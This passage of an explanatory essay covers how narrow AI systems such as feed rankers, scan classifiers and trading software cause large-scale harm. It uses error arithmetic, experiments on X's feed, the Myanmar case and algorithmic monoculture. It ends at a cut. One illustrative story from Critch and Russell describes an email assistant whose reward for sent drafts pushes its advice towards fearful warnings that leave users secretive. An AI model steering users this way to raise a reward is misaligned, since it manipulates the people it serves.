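# How narrow AI systems cause large-scale harm, and why the size of their failures is hard to predict

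## What a narrow system is, and what makes a failure large

A narrow AI system can do only one kind of task, such as ranking posts, reading chest scans or placing orders on a stock exchange. General-purpose AI systems can do many kinds. The large language models behind ChatGPT, for example, can write, translate, summarise and program. Much of the current debate about the dangers of AI concerns general-purpose systems, but narrow ones have been in use for longer, including in medicine, advertising and banking.

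The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), a review by 96 experts that governments requested, defines narrow AI as specialised for one task or a few very similar ones. It excludes such systems on the grounds that general-purpose AI had progressed faster and researchers had studied its risks less. But it notes that narrow AI can also pose significant risks, including biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful treatment recommendations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also excludes self-driving cars and other narrow systems. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of recorded real-world incidents, concluded that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with what a model can do. Many of the incidents it covers involve single-purpose software.

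"Narrow" describes the range of tasks a system performs, not the size of its effects. Two other quantities help determine how large a failure can be. The first is reach, the number of people or decisions a system affects in a given time. A chess program and an email spam filter each do one task, but the filter may sort billions of messages while the chess program plays a few games. A general-purpose chatbot in a small office does dozens of tasks but serves only ten people. The second quantity is how far the consequences of a single decision spread. A misread scan can kill a patient, but the damage usually stops with that patient and the family. The effects of a large sell order spread further because it moves a price and other traders react to the new price.

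### Three systems and how developers make them

Three kinds of narrow system illustrate most of what can go wrong. One is the recommender system, which ranks feeds. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022) defines it as an algorithm that chooses which items from a large set to show a user. When Twitter, now X, published its ranking code in 2023, it said the system ran about 5 billion times a day and took under 1.5 seconds per run on average.

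A medical image classifier takes a scan and returns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", often with a probability. Hospitals can use the label to decide which scans a radiologist reads first, or as a second opinion.

A trading algorithm decides when to buy or sell, how much and at what price, and sends the order to an exchange without waiting for a person to approve it.

Developers build modern feed rankers and image classifiers by training them on many examples, such as 100,000 scans that radiologists have labelled. The program, a neural network, contains many adjustable numbers called weights, and its first guesses are worthless. After each batch of guesses, a procedure compares them with the correct labels and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the mistakes. After enough rounds, the guesses become good. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain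 in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the first layers of such a network may come to detect edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers combine into more complex patterns. Since these patterns aren't written down, nobody can look up the rule that the finished system follows and check it line by line.

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. The objective is the quantity that training pushes up or down. For an image classifier, it is usually a penalty for wrong labels. CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026) reports that the scoring for X's feed is meant to increase positive actions such as likes and reduce negative ones such as blocks. The objective stands in for something its owner cares about but cannot measure directly. A platform can count likes much more easily than it can measure whether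 people are glad, a week later, that they spent the evening scrolling.

Much trading software involves no training. A programmer writes a fixed rule, for instance to sell a thousand shares every minute until none remain, and the computer follows it. Whether such software counts as AI is debatable, and the same doubt applies to many systems outside finance. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) cites research showing that many "intelligent" systems in public agencies are simple models with hand-written rules. The label matters little to the size of a failure, because a fixed rule that acts thousands of times an hour without anyone's approval can do damage on the same scale as a trained model.

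Developers also use general-purpose technology for narrow jobs, which is another reason the line between narrow and general systems is unclear. In January 2026 X released new code for its main feed, which CGTN reported runs on the same transformer architecture as Grok, the language model of the AI company xAI. The transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models. PPC Land, a marketing news site, quoted documentation saying that the engineers had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". Sharing an architecture with a language model does not mean the ranker can hold a conversation. The overlap can go further in medicine, where Bengio and colleagues give the example of a general-purpose model that developers train further on a large collection of radiological images.

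Whether that last system counts as narrow depends on whether we classify it by its job or by the model it is built on. Under the definition in Bengio, a general-purpose model is still general-purpose after developers adapt it to a smaller set of tasks. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) extends the category to systems that run on a specialised model derived from a general-purpose one. Classifying systems by their underlying model is useful for overseeing the companies that build large models, but the job is a better guide for estimating damage. By that standard, a hospital that uses a general-purpose model only to label chest scans is running a narrow system, whatever else the model could do.

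### When the software works and people still suffer harm

A failure here means an outcome that harms people or defeats the purpose of the system. Sometimes the software has malfunctioned. Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities, based on their answers to a questionnaire. According to Hoffmann, the program mishandled major conditions, including diabetes and cerebral palsy, and made incorrect calculations for more than 19% of the people in the scheme. In Michigan, an algorithm called MIDAS falsely flagged over 20,000 cases of unemployment benefit fraud. One of the accused, Brian Russell, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Raji and colleagues, who describe his case, complain that scholars and policymakers tend to debate the ethics of such products without first asking whether they work.

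In other cases the software works as its developers intended. Starbucks introduced a scheduling algorithm that matched shifts to predicted customer traffic. Employees' schedules changed constantly, often at short notice, and their hours swung from week to week. The Chicago police adopted ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and alerts officers. An evaluation found that it led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier number, and that officers reached the scene of emergency calls later as a result. Hoffmann uses "integration harm" for the unintended harm that results from putting a functioning system into a particular setting. She reserves "harm by design" for systems whose developers meant them to hurt someone, such as autonomous weapons.

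In a random sample of 200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful events and near misses, Hoffmann linked 89 to errors, malfunctions, degraded performance or bias, more than to any other cause. This is good evidence that broken systems often reach the public, but not a reliable measure of their share of all harm. The database depends on journalists, who are more likely to cover a wrongful arrest than an unstable work rota. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm is underrepresented for this reason.

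The difference also affects how people discover the harm. An engineer can find a malfunction by comparing outputs with correct answers. That comparison would not have exposed the trouble at Starbucks, where each schedule could be a good solution to the problem the company had set, so someone had to ask the staff.

### "Bigger than expected" and "worse than expected"

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) uses a decision tree about accountability to sort harms that affect a whole society. The first question is whether a unified group, such as a company, is primarily responsible for the technology. If not, the harm falls under "diffusion of responsibility". The paper's example is the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs from many firms interacted and briefly drove down the US stock market. If there is such a group, the next question is whether it expected the technology to have a major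 effect on society. If it expected a small effect and caused a large one, the impact is "bigger than expected". If it expected a large effect but no substantial risk, the impact is "worse than expected". The remaining branches cover creators who saw the danger and went ahead, then criminals and states that set out to do harm.

A fictional story about an advice chatbot shows how a failure can be "bigger than expected". In a six-month trial, users report large benefits and almost no regrets. The developers then release a free version, and more than half of people in their twenties use it regularly. The bot often suggests getting some distance from whatever is causing stress, as it did in the trial. But the trial did not recruit groups of friends, so each person heard this advice alone. After the release, whole groups of friends hear it together, learn that the others are also thinking of quitting,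 and leave their jobs or colleges at the same time.

In the story for "worse than expected", a company with over a billion users introduces an email assistant that it knows will matter. The assistant drafts replies and privately explains to the user why each might be wise. Training rewards it whenever the user sends the draft. Nervous users send more drafts, so the explanations shift towards warnings about whom a message might offend, and over several years people grow secretive and easily hurt. The company had foreseen how many people the assistant would affect, but wrongly expected the effect to be good.

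Both stories are invented, so they are not evidence of how often such things happen. They illustrate two mistakes a developer can make before release, one about the scale of a system's effects and the other about their direction. Critch and Russell add that scale is harder to estimate because the harm from one decision can depend on how many others the system is making. For example, a bot that persuades one person to spend a lunch break in Central Park does no harm, but a million copies giving the same advice at once produce a dangerous crowd.

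### A basic account of size

Setting that complication aside for a moment, a simple product gives a first estimate:

**expected harm = decisions per day × error rate × harm per error × days until detection**

"Expected" here means the average over many possible outcomes. The error rate is the fraction of decisions that do harm, including those that were correct by the system's own objective, as in the Starbucks case. Detection time runs from the start of the failure until someone notices it and can stop it.

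A system with 99.9% accuracy, which is excellent by most standards, would still make 10,000 errors a day if it made 10 million decisions a day. If nobody found the fault for 30 days, the total would be 300,000 errors. At $2 per error, the loss would be $600,000; at $500, it would be $150 million. The loss is the product of the number of decisions per day, the error rate, the number of days before the fault is found and the cost per error, so a tenfold reduction in any one of these reduces the loss tenfold. For example, finding the fault in three days would cut the number of errors to 30,000, and so would raising accuracy to 99.99%.

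A system with a much smaller reach can make a similar number of errors if its error rate is high and nobody detects the problem for years. At 500 decisions a day and an error rate of 20%, it makes about 110,000 errors in three years. In one real case, a testing organisation used voice recognition to catch people who had sent a substitute to sit an English test for a British visa. Hoffmann reports that over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, but they rejected more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas and began deportations. A figure of 97% ought to have stopped the process within days. Detection was also slow in Arkansas, where people complained for a long time, but neither the agency nor the vendor found the error until a lawsuit forced them to inspect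 the software.

The product does not account for a shared fault, which can make many errors occur at once. Ten million errors on one day in a thousand have the same average as 10,000 every day, but are far harder to absorb. The product also leaves out spread, where one system's mistake causes problems in others connected to it, and feedback, where a system's outputs alter the data it later learns from and so change its error rate.

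Even where the formula fits, a developer may not know any of its terms before release. The number of decisions depends on how popular the product becomes. Tests measure the error rate only on the cases testers happened to collect, and the harm from each error depends on what people do with the output. Detection time depends on complaints, audits and courts, which the developer mostly does not control.

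The uncertainties in the four estimates also multiply. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, a forecast loss of $600,000 is compatible with anything from about $7,400 to nearly $49 million. The extremes require all four mistakes to be in the same direction. If the mistakes were independent, some would cancel, and a typical threefold error in each estimate would produce a typical error of about ninefold in the total. But assuming independence is optimistic, because a product that becomes far more popular than its developers planned also attracts people unlike those in the trial, as the advice chatbot did. A mistake about reach therefore tends to come with mistakes about the error rate and the harm.

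## Small effects on very large numbers of people

A feed ranker can do harm even if none of its decisions looks like a mistake. Choosing which post comes first has a tiny effect on the person scrolling, but the ranker makes billions of these choices a day, and many of them can influence people in the same direction.

### How a ranker orders a feed

When someone opens X's main feed, "For You", the software first selects posts it might show. In the 2023 version that Twitter described, it chose about 1,500 from hundreds of millions. On average, half came from accounts the user followed. The system found the others mainly by looking for posts that matched the user's interests or that similar people had reacted to.

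Next, a neural network with about 48 million weights predicted how the user would respond to each candidate post. For each post, it estimated ten probabilities, including the chance of a like, a repost and a reply. Facebook's ranking works in a similar way, and Facebook (2021) gives the example of a user called Juan. If Juan often interacts with Saanvi and has responded to more videos than photos, the model gives Saanvi's new video a higher chance of a like than Wei's photo, so the video goes higher in his feed.

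The software then combines the predictions into one number:

**score = sum of (weight of each response × its predicted probability)**

The company sets these weights by hand, according to how much it values each kind of response. They are separate from the millions of weights inside the network. Finally, the software sorts the posts by score, applies some filters and mixes in advertisements.

Social Media Today lists several of the weights that X has published. A reply counts for 13.5, a reply that the post's author answers counts for 75, and opening the conversation and staying for at least two minutes counts for 10. The table applies these three weights to two posts, using invented probabilities.

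| Predicted response | Weight | Explanation of a tax bill | Insult to a politician |
|---|---|---|---|
| User replies | 13.5 | 0.5% | 5% |
| User replies and the author responds | 75 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| User stays for two minutes | 10 | 9% | 4% |
| **Score** | | **1.04** | **1.23** |

The insult comes first because it draws more replies. If an engineer halved the weight for replies, the explanation would score 1.01 and the insult 0.89, and the order would flip for every user with similar predictions.

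Platforms adjust these weights often. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan notes that Twitter kept them outside its main code for this reason and had to publish them separately. The company withheld the trained models and the user data, so outsiders could not run the system to see which kinds of content it tended to amplify. Narayanan was glad that the system did not track whether a user pauses on a post while scrolling, because people stare at plenty of trashy content that they would never repost. The documentation that X (2026) released for its newer, Grok-based ranker does include this signal, listed as "dwell" among 15 predicted responses. The newer ranker still scores posts with a weighted sum.

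The position of a post in a feed affects whether people choose it. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people screenshots of Reddit's "popular" feed and asked them to pick one to three posts out of ten that they would like to read more about. They rotated the order so that different people saw the same post in different places. Moving a post from the top to somewhere between sixth and tenth place cut the odds that someone would pick it by about 40%. Participants rarely mentioned position as a reason for their choices. Position also did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was, so the experiment shows an effect on attention but provides little evidence about belief.

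### Why a shift nobody notices can matter

Suppose a change to a feed with ten million users raises the share who hold some opinion from 20% to 21%. That is 100,000 more people, but nobody could pick out which ones had changed, and each of them would probably credit an argument they had read. These changes add up when the ranking system favours the same kind of content for everyone, whereas most would cancel out if it pushed people in random directions.

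Such a shift is also hard to measure. If about a fifth of people hold the opinion, a researcher who compares two groups of 600 gets a margin of error of roughly 4.5 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 12,000 people in each group. An effect that is large in total can therefore go undetected in most studies.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that a commercial ranker has shifted opinion. The experiment ran without X's cooperation in the summer of 2023, when users could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The researchers recruited, through the polling company YouGov, Americans who used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person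 to one of the two feeds, paid them to stay on it and surveyed them again after about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people finished.

Before the experiment, 76% of the participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off, by comparing people within each group who switched feeds with those who didn't.

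Switching on X's algorithmic feed raised the average score of the 1,206 people in the first comparison for having the same policy priorities as Republicans, such as inflation, immigration and crime. Their score was 4.7 percentage points higher than that of people who stayed on the chronological feed, with a 95% interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.7 to 8.7 points. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and less likely to cut back their use of X.

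Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among the 3,759 people who had started with it, those who were switched off it and those who kept it differed by one point or less on each of these political measures, well within what chance would produce. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with or their hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarization).

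Part of the explanation is what the algorithm showed people. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen on each feed. Between the chronological feed and the algorithmic one, the share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Posts from news organisations fell from 26.7% to 11.3%, and posts from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

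Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. The algorithm introduced users to conservative activists, and some users started following them, which put the activists' posts in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. Someone who has used the algorithm for years may have a list of followed accounts that it helped build, and turning it off doesn't change that list.

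This account is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. People were randomly assigned a feed for the seven weeks, but they had chosen their earlier feed themselves. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, had more education and used X more often. Reweighting the data to even out such differences did not remove the contrast, but the two groups could still differ in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they like to control what they read.

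The shift could have happened without anyone at X intending it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, an outside researcher who runs a data science laboratory at Sapienza University of Rome, suggested that the algorithm promoted whatever political content drew the most engagement, which happened to be conservative in that place and period. If he is right, the same objective could favour other politics elsewhere. The experiment cannot confirm or rule out this explanation, because it measured what the feed contained but not why the algorithm promoted it.

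### An earlier null result on Facebook and Instagram

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known earlier experiment on feed algorithms, which found no significant political effect. During the 2020 US election campaign, the researchers worked with Meta to move a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language. But over the three-month study, their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarization did not change significantly.

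The two experiments conflict less than their main findings suggest. Guess and colleagues tested only what happens when people leave the algorithm, and on X leaving it had no measurable effect either. If the effect comes through the accounts people follow, it would persist after long-time users leave the algorithm, so studying those users would miss it. This is still a guess about Facebook and Instagram. Testing it would require users with little previous exposure to those platforms' algorithms, and the X result cannot replace that test.

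A finding of "no significant effect" also does not rule out a small one. The Facebook study was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. If the answers follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would move about 1.2% of people across the midpoint, or 120,000 in every ten million. This is close to zero by the usual standards of social science, but it matters when a company has a very large user base, and an experiment can barely detect it. The study also could not measure what would happen if a whole country switched feeds, because almost everyone each participant knew stayed on the old one.

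### Re-ranking hostile posts

Switching feeds changes many things at once, including how much news, entertainment and activism people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only people's exposure to hostile political posts. Their browser extension reordered a user's For You feed on X before it appeared on the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight traits, including support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties, and a post with at least four of them counted as hostile. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

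The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American partisans. After three days without any change, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added about 11 a day for others. Control groups kept their ordinary feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. Compared with their control groups, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer (interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder (interval 0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes to about three years of growth in partisan hostility in the United States.

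Few participants could have reported this themselves. Across all groups, 74% said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their use of X, and most of the others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. In surveys inside the feed, people who saw extra hostile posts reported more anger and sadness, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. That survey came a day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the change in feelings towards the other party lasted. The sample left out people who use X only on their phones and people whose feeds contain little politics.

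This result is compatible with the finding of Gauthier and colleagues that X's algorithm did not affect hostility between the parties, because the extension cut exposure to hostile posts by 91%, a far larger change than any that X's own ranker made to political content in 2023. Together the two studies suggest that hostile posts can change how people feel about their political opponents, but that switching to X's ordinary ranking did not change those feelings enough to measure. The extension experiment did not measure how X was already affecting its users.

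Piccardi and colleagues argue that a platform could demote hostile posts with little harm to its business, because likes, reposts and time spent on X did not change significantly. Here too, the study could have missed a small effect. In the group that saw fewer hostile posts, the rate of likes was 4.15%, against 4.96% in its control group. That gap could easily be due to chance in a study of this size. If it were real, the platform would lose about a sixth of its likes, which would be a serious loss for an advertising business.

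### From percentage points to people

Suppose ten million users like those who began on the chronological feed all switched on X's algorithm. The score for policy priorities runs from 0 to 1 and can take values in between, such as a third or two thirds, so the 4.7% effect would be equivalent to 470,000 people moving all the way from 0 to 1, or about 1.4 million people each moving by a third. The question about the Trump investigations has only two possible outcomes, so its effect can be counted in people. Another 550,000 would consider the investigations unacceptable.

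Ten million people is a realistic number. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that about 21% of American adults, or 54 to 55 million people, say they use X. If 24% of them used the chronological feed, as in the sample, that would be around 13 million people.

The effect per person is much less certain. The estimate of 470,000 for policy priorities has an interval from 70,000 to 870,000, and the interval for the Trump question runs from 80,000 to just over a million. The lower figures would still matter in a close election, but they are near enough to zero that a second experiment could easily find no effect. The result is still worth taking seriously, partly because the researchers also combined all the questions about policy and current events into a single index, which guards against picking out lucky results. The index moved in the conservative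 direction by 0.12 standard deviations, and chance alone would produce a difference that large only about four times in a thousand.

The multiplication is also accurate only if the ten million have the same political mix as the sample, because Republicans and independents accounted for most of the movement, while Democrats barely changed. People would also have to react as they did when only a few hundred of them switched. If millions switched, the activists would gain large new audiences and might post differently, and whole groups of friends would change feeds together, as in the story of the advice chatbot. The total effect could then be larger or smaller than the product.

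X has also replaced the 2023 algorithm with the Grok-based ranker. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) records a statement by Elon Musk, who owns X, that the company would update the system every 24 to 48 hours. The experiment measured one version of the algorithm on one platform, in one country, over a few months. An estimate for today's feed would need a new experiment, and the feed would probably have changed again by the time the results came out.

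The experiment also relied on survey answers rather than observed votes, and participants knew which feed they were using, which could have affected what they said. It is unclear, too, whether the change was harmful. People revise their political priorities all the time, often for good reasons, and a reader who welcomes this shift will not call it a failure. The experiment does establish that a system built to rank posts can move opinion by an amount that neither its users nor, perhaps, its owner would notice.

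### Facebook and the violence in Myanmar

The harm in Myanmar is well established, but the role of Facebook's ranker in it is far less clear. In August 2017 the country's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. For years beforehand, people had used Facebook to spread posts that described the Rohingya as vermin or invaders and called for their removal.

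In 2018, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported that Facebook had been a useful instrument for people who wanted to spread hatred in Myanmar, where for most users Facebook was the internet. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. It did not estimate how much of the violence the platform had caused, but called for an independent and thorough examination of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide figures on the spread of hate speech in the country.

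Amnesty International made a stronger claim in 2022, that Facebook's ranking algorithms, by optimizing for engagement, had actively amplified content that incited violence against the Rohingya. It argued that Meta had contributed substantially to the abuses and owed the survivors compensation. Meta had already conceded in 2018, after commissioning an outside assessment, that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. In response to Amnesty, it expressed support for efforts to hold the army accountable and pointed to its later safety work in Myanmar. Meta did not accept in either statement that its ranking had driven the violence.

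The ranking may well have made things worse. A formula that rewards replies and shares will favour inflammatory posts wherever such posts draw more of them, and the experiments on X show that the content of a feed can shift attitudes within weeks. But measuring how much of the harm the ranking caused would require comparing its effects with those of a chronological feed given to people at random. Nobody ran that experiment in Myanmar in the years before 2017, and nobody could ethically run it now. A chronological feed would also have contained hatred, since many people followed the pages that published it. Some of the damage therefore came from posts that moderators should have removed, whatever their position in the feed.

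The links between a post and an attack are even harder to trace. The X studies measured the average shift in opinion, from which researchers can infer little about the behaviour of the small number of people who commit violence. Many of the killers were soldiers acting in an organised military operation. Facebook may have influenced them directly, or made the public more willing to tolerate what they did, or changed little about a campaign that the generals would have ordered anyway. Hostility towards the Rohingya was also much older than the platform, and officials, monks and newspapers spread it by other means. With complete records from Meta, researchers could work out which posts the ranking had promoted and how many people saw them, but they would still not know what the army would have done if Facebook had sorted its posts by date.

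## One model behind many decisions, and errors that coincide

A small software firm can reach millions of people, as a social media company's feed ranker does, by selling the same model to hundreds of banks, hospitals or employers. The buyers make their decisions separately, but their copies of the model all make the same mistakes. Researchers call it algorithmic monoculture when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The term comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone has planted the same crop.

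A shared fault can cluster errors without changing their average number. Suppose a hundred banks use their own methods and each wrongly rejects 1% of good borrowers. If they all switch to one model with the same error rate, the errors become more likely to happen at the same time or to affect the same people.

### The same average with a wider spread

Let N be the number of decisions and p the probability that any one of them is wrong. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between the errors in any two decisions. It is 0 if an error in one decision is no help in predicting an error in another, and 1 if the decisions are always right or wrong together. The expected number of errors is Np, whatever the value of ρ. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from this average, is:

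**variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

The part before the bracket is the variance for independent errors. The bracket adds the effect of correlation between every pair of decisions. There are so many pairs that even a tiny correlation matters. Taking the square root gives the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the errors. For 10,000 decisions with a 1% error rate, the results are:

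| Correlation (ρ) | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | about 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 100 |
| 1 | 100 | about 995 |

Suppose a model makes 10,000 decisions, each with a 1% chance of error. If the errors are independent, the total will usually be between 80 and 120. If their correlation is 1, there will be no errors 99% of the time and 10,000 errors the other 1%.

Even a small correlation between errors can make their total much harder to predict. If each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong, a correlation of 0.01 means that when one decision is wrong, the chance that another is wrong rises to about 2%. For ten thousand decisions, this makes the standard deviation of the number of errors about ten times larger than if the errors were independent, and the effect grows with scale. For ten million decisions, the expected number of errors is 100,000 in both cases,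 but the standard deviation rises from about 315 to about 99,500, because correlated errors don't average out as independent ones largely do. The same arithmetic applies to trading firms with similar strategies, and to test cases that resemble each other, which provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases.

### One applicant and ten employers

Suppose a qualified woman applies to ten employers, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting her. If their errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject her is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one algorithm that gives the same answer every time, the probability is 10%, the same as if she had applied to only one.

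This kind of harm barely shows up in the total number of errors. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each of the 10,000 decisions has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the employers decide independently, the standard deviation of the total is about 10. If they share an algorithm whose errors are independent from one applicant to the next, it rises only to about 31, because very few pairs of decisions concern the same person. But the 100 expected errors then fall on about ten people, whom every employer rejects. With independent employers, they would fall on about 96 people, nearly all of whom would lose just one of their ten chances.

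### How a more accurate algorithm can leave both firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even if conditions never change. The usual warning about monoculture is that a shared algorithm works well until conditions change, and then fails everywhere.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The candidates differ in true value, which the firms cannot observe. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm from a single vendor. The human evaluators are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Candidates accept any offer they get.

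The result needs two conditions. One is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top choice is still better, on average, than its second choice. The other is that the firm hiring second does better, on average, if its competitor used a less accurate ranking, because that tends to leave better candidates available. If both hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm should adopt whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither adopted it.

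The damage comes from the second hire, because a firm that shares the first firm's list gets the algorithm's runner-up, while a firm with its own evaluator gets a fresh opinion of everyone who is left. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two jobs to fill. After hiring its favourite, it can take the runner-up or meet again the next day to rank the remaining candidates. If the first condition holds, it should meet again.

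An invented example shows how the trap works. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to either firm. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.5 for human evaluators and 0.46 for the algorithm, a human puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm does so 59.8% of the time. The average value of each firm's hire is then:

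| Who uses the algorithm | Firm 1 | Firm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 124.1 | 124.1 |
| Only firm 1 | 127.7 | 122.9 |
| Both firms | 123.6 | 123.6 |

Firm 1 gains by adopting the algorithm. Firm 2 then does better by adopting it too, and both end up about half a point below where they started.

The loss in this example is small, and it occurs only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. The second firm would keep its human evaluator if the algorithm were less accurate, and both firms would gain from sharing the algorithm if it were more accurate. The theorem guarantees that such a range exists, but not that any real product falls within it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the welfare loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare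 there.

### People whom every system fails

Institutions that buy from different suppliers can still end up with similar models. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on the common finding that developers can often train many machine learning models that perform equally well overall but give different results for the same person. Developers could therefore build varied models, but they often adopt a popular design or its usual settings without checking whether it suits the task, which makes separately built models behave alike.

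Bommasani and colleagues (2022) found that models that shared training data were more likely to give the same people bad outcomes, and that the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for demographic groups. Building models from the same general-purpose model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted it.

In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues looked for the same pattern in commercial products. They recorded which systems failed which people in a "failure matrix", a table with a row for each person and a column for each system. An ordinary accuracy test measures the failures in one column, so it cannot identify people whom every system fails, and who would gain nothing by switching to a competitor. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three would be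 expected to fail the same person in one case per thousand.

The data came from an earlier audit of commercial systems that process images, speech or text, which covered three systems of each kind and eleven datasets in all. In every setting, people tended to get the same outcome from all the systems. Toups and colleagues also compared skin-disease models with board-certified dermatologists. The models' outcomes were similar to one another, and the dermatologists' were even more alike. Replacing software with people therefore does not guarantee an independent second opinion. But the models' predictions also showed a form of racial disparity that was absent from the dermatologists'.

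*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) is a rare study that measures the correlation between models' errors, though it tests general-purpose models. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, while Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. These models are now old, and the figure is not adjusted for events that surprise every sensible forecaster.

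### Shared flaws or hard questions

Suppose two models each answer 80% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they will agree on 68%. Now suppose each model gets 99% right on the easy half of the questions and 61% right on the hard half. The models will agree on about 75% of the questions and both be wrong on 7.6%, even if they have no flaw in common.

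Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, and of 451 models to 11,994 harder ones. Two earlier methods had measured how much the models agreed beyond a baseline that ignored question difficulty. When Jo and colleagues accounted for difficulty, this excess agreement shrank substantially, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than the new baseline.

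But they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own mistakes, so a group of very similar models can look independent when there are no different models to compare it with. They demonstrated this with 57 small models that predict whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Forty of these were random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. When the researchers analysed the forests alone, the forests' errors looked almost uncorrelated, because the method attributed shared mistakes to the difficulty of the cases. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added other kinds of models, some of which got those cases right.

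Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement. They could not determine whether the 72 language models had little in common or were so alike that the method could not detect their similarity.

The reason every system fails the same person does not change the harm to them, but it does affect the remedy. If the case is hard for any model, another supplier's product will probably fail too, but if the systems share a flaw, a model built differently could help. The joint failures in Toups's data are real under any baseline, but the data do not show which of these remedies would work.

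### A flaw in an algorithm for millions of patients

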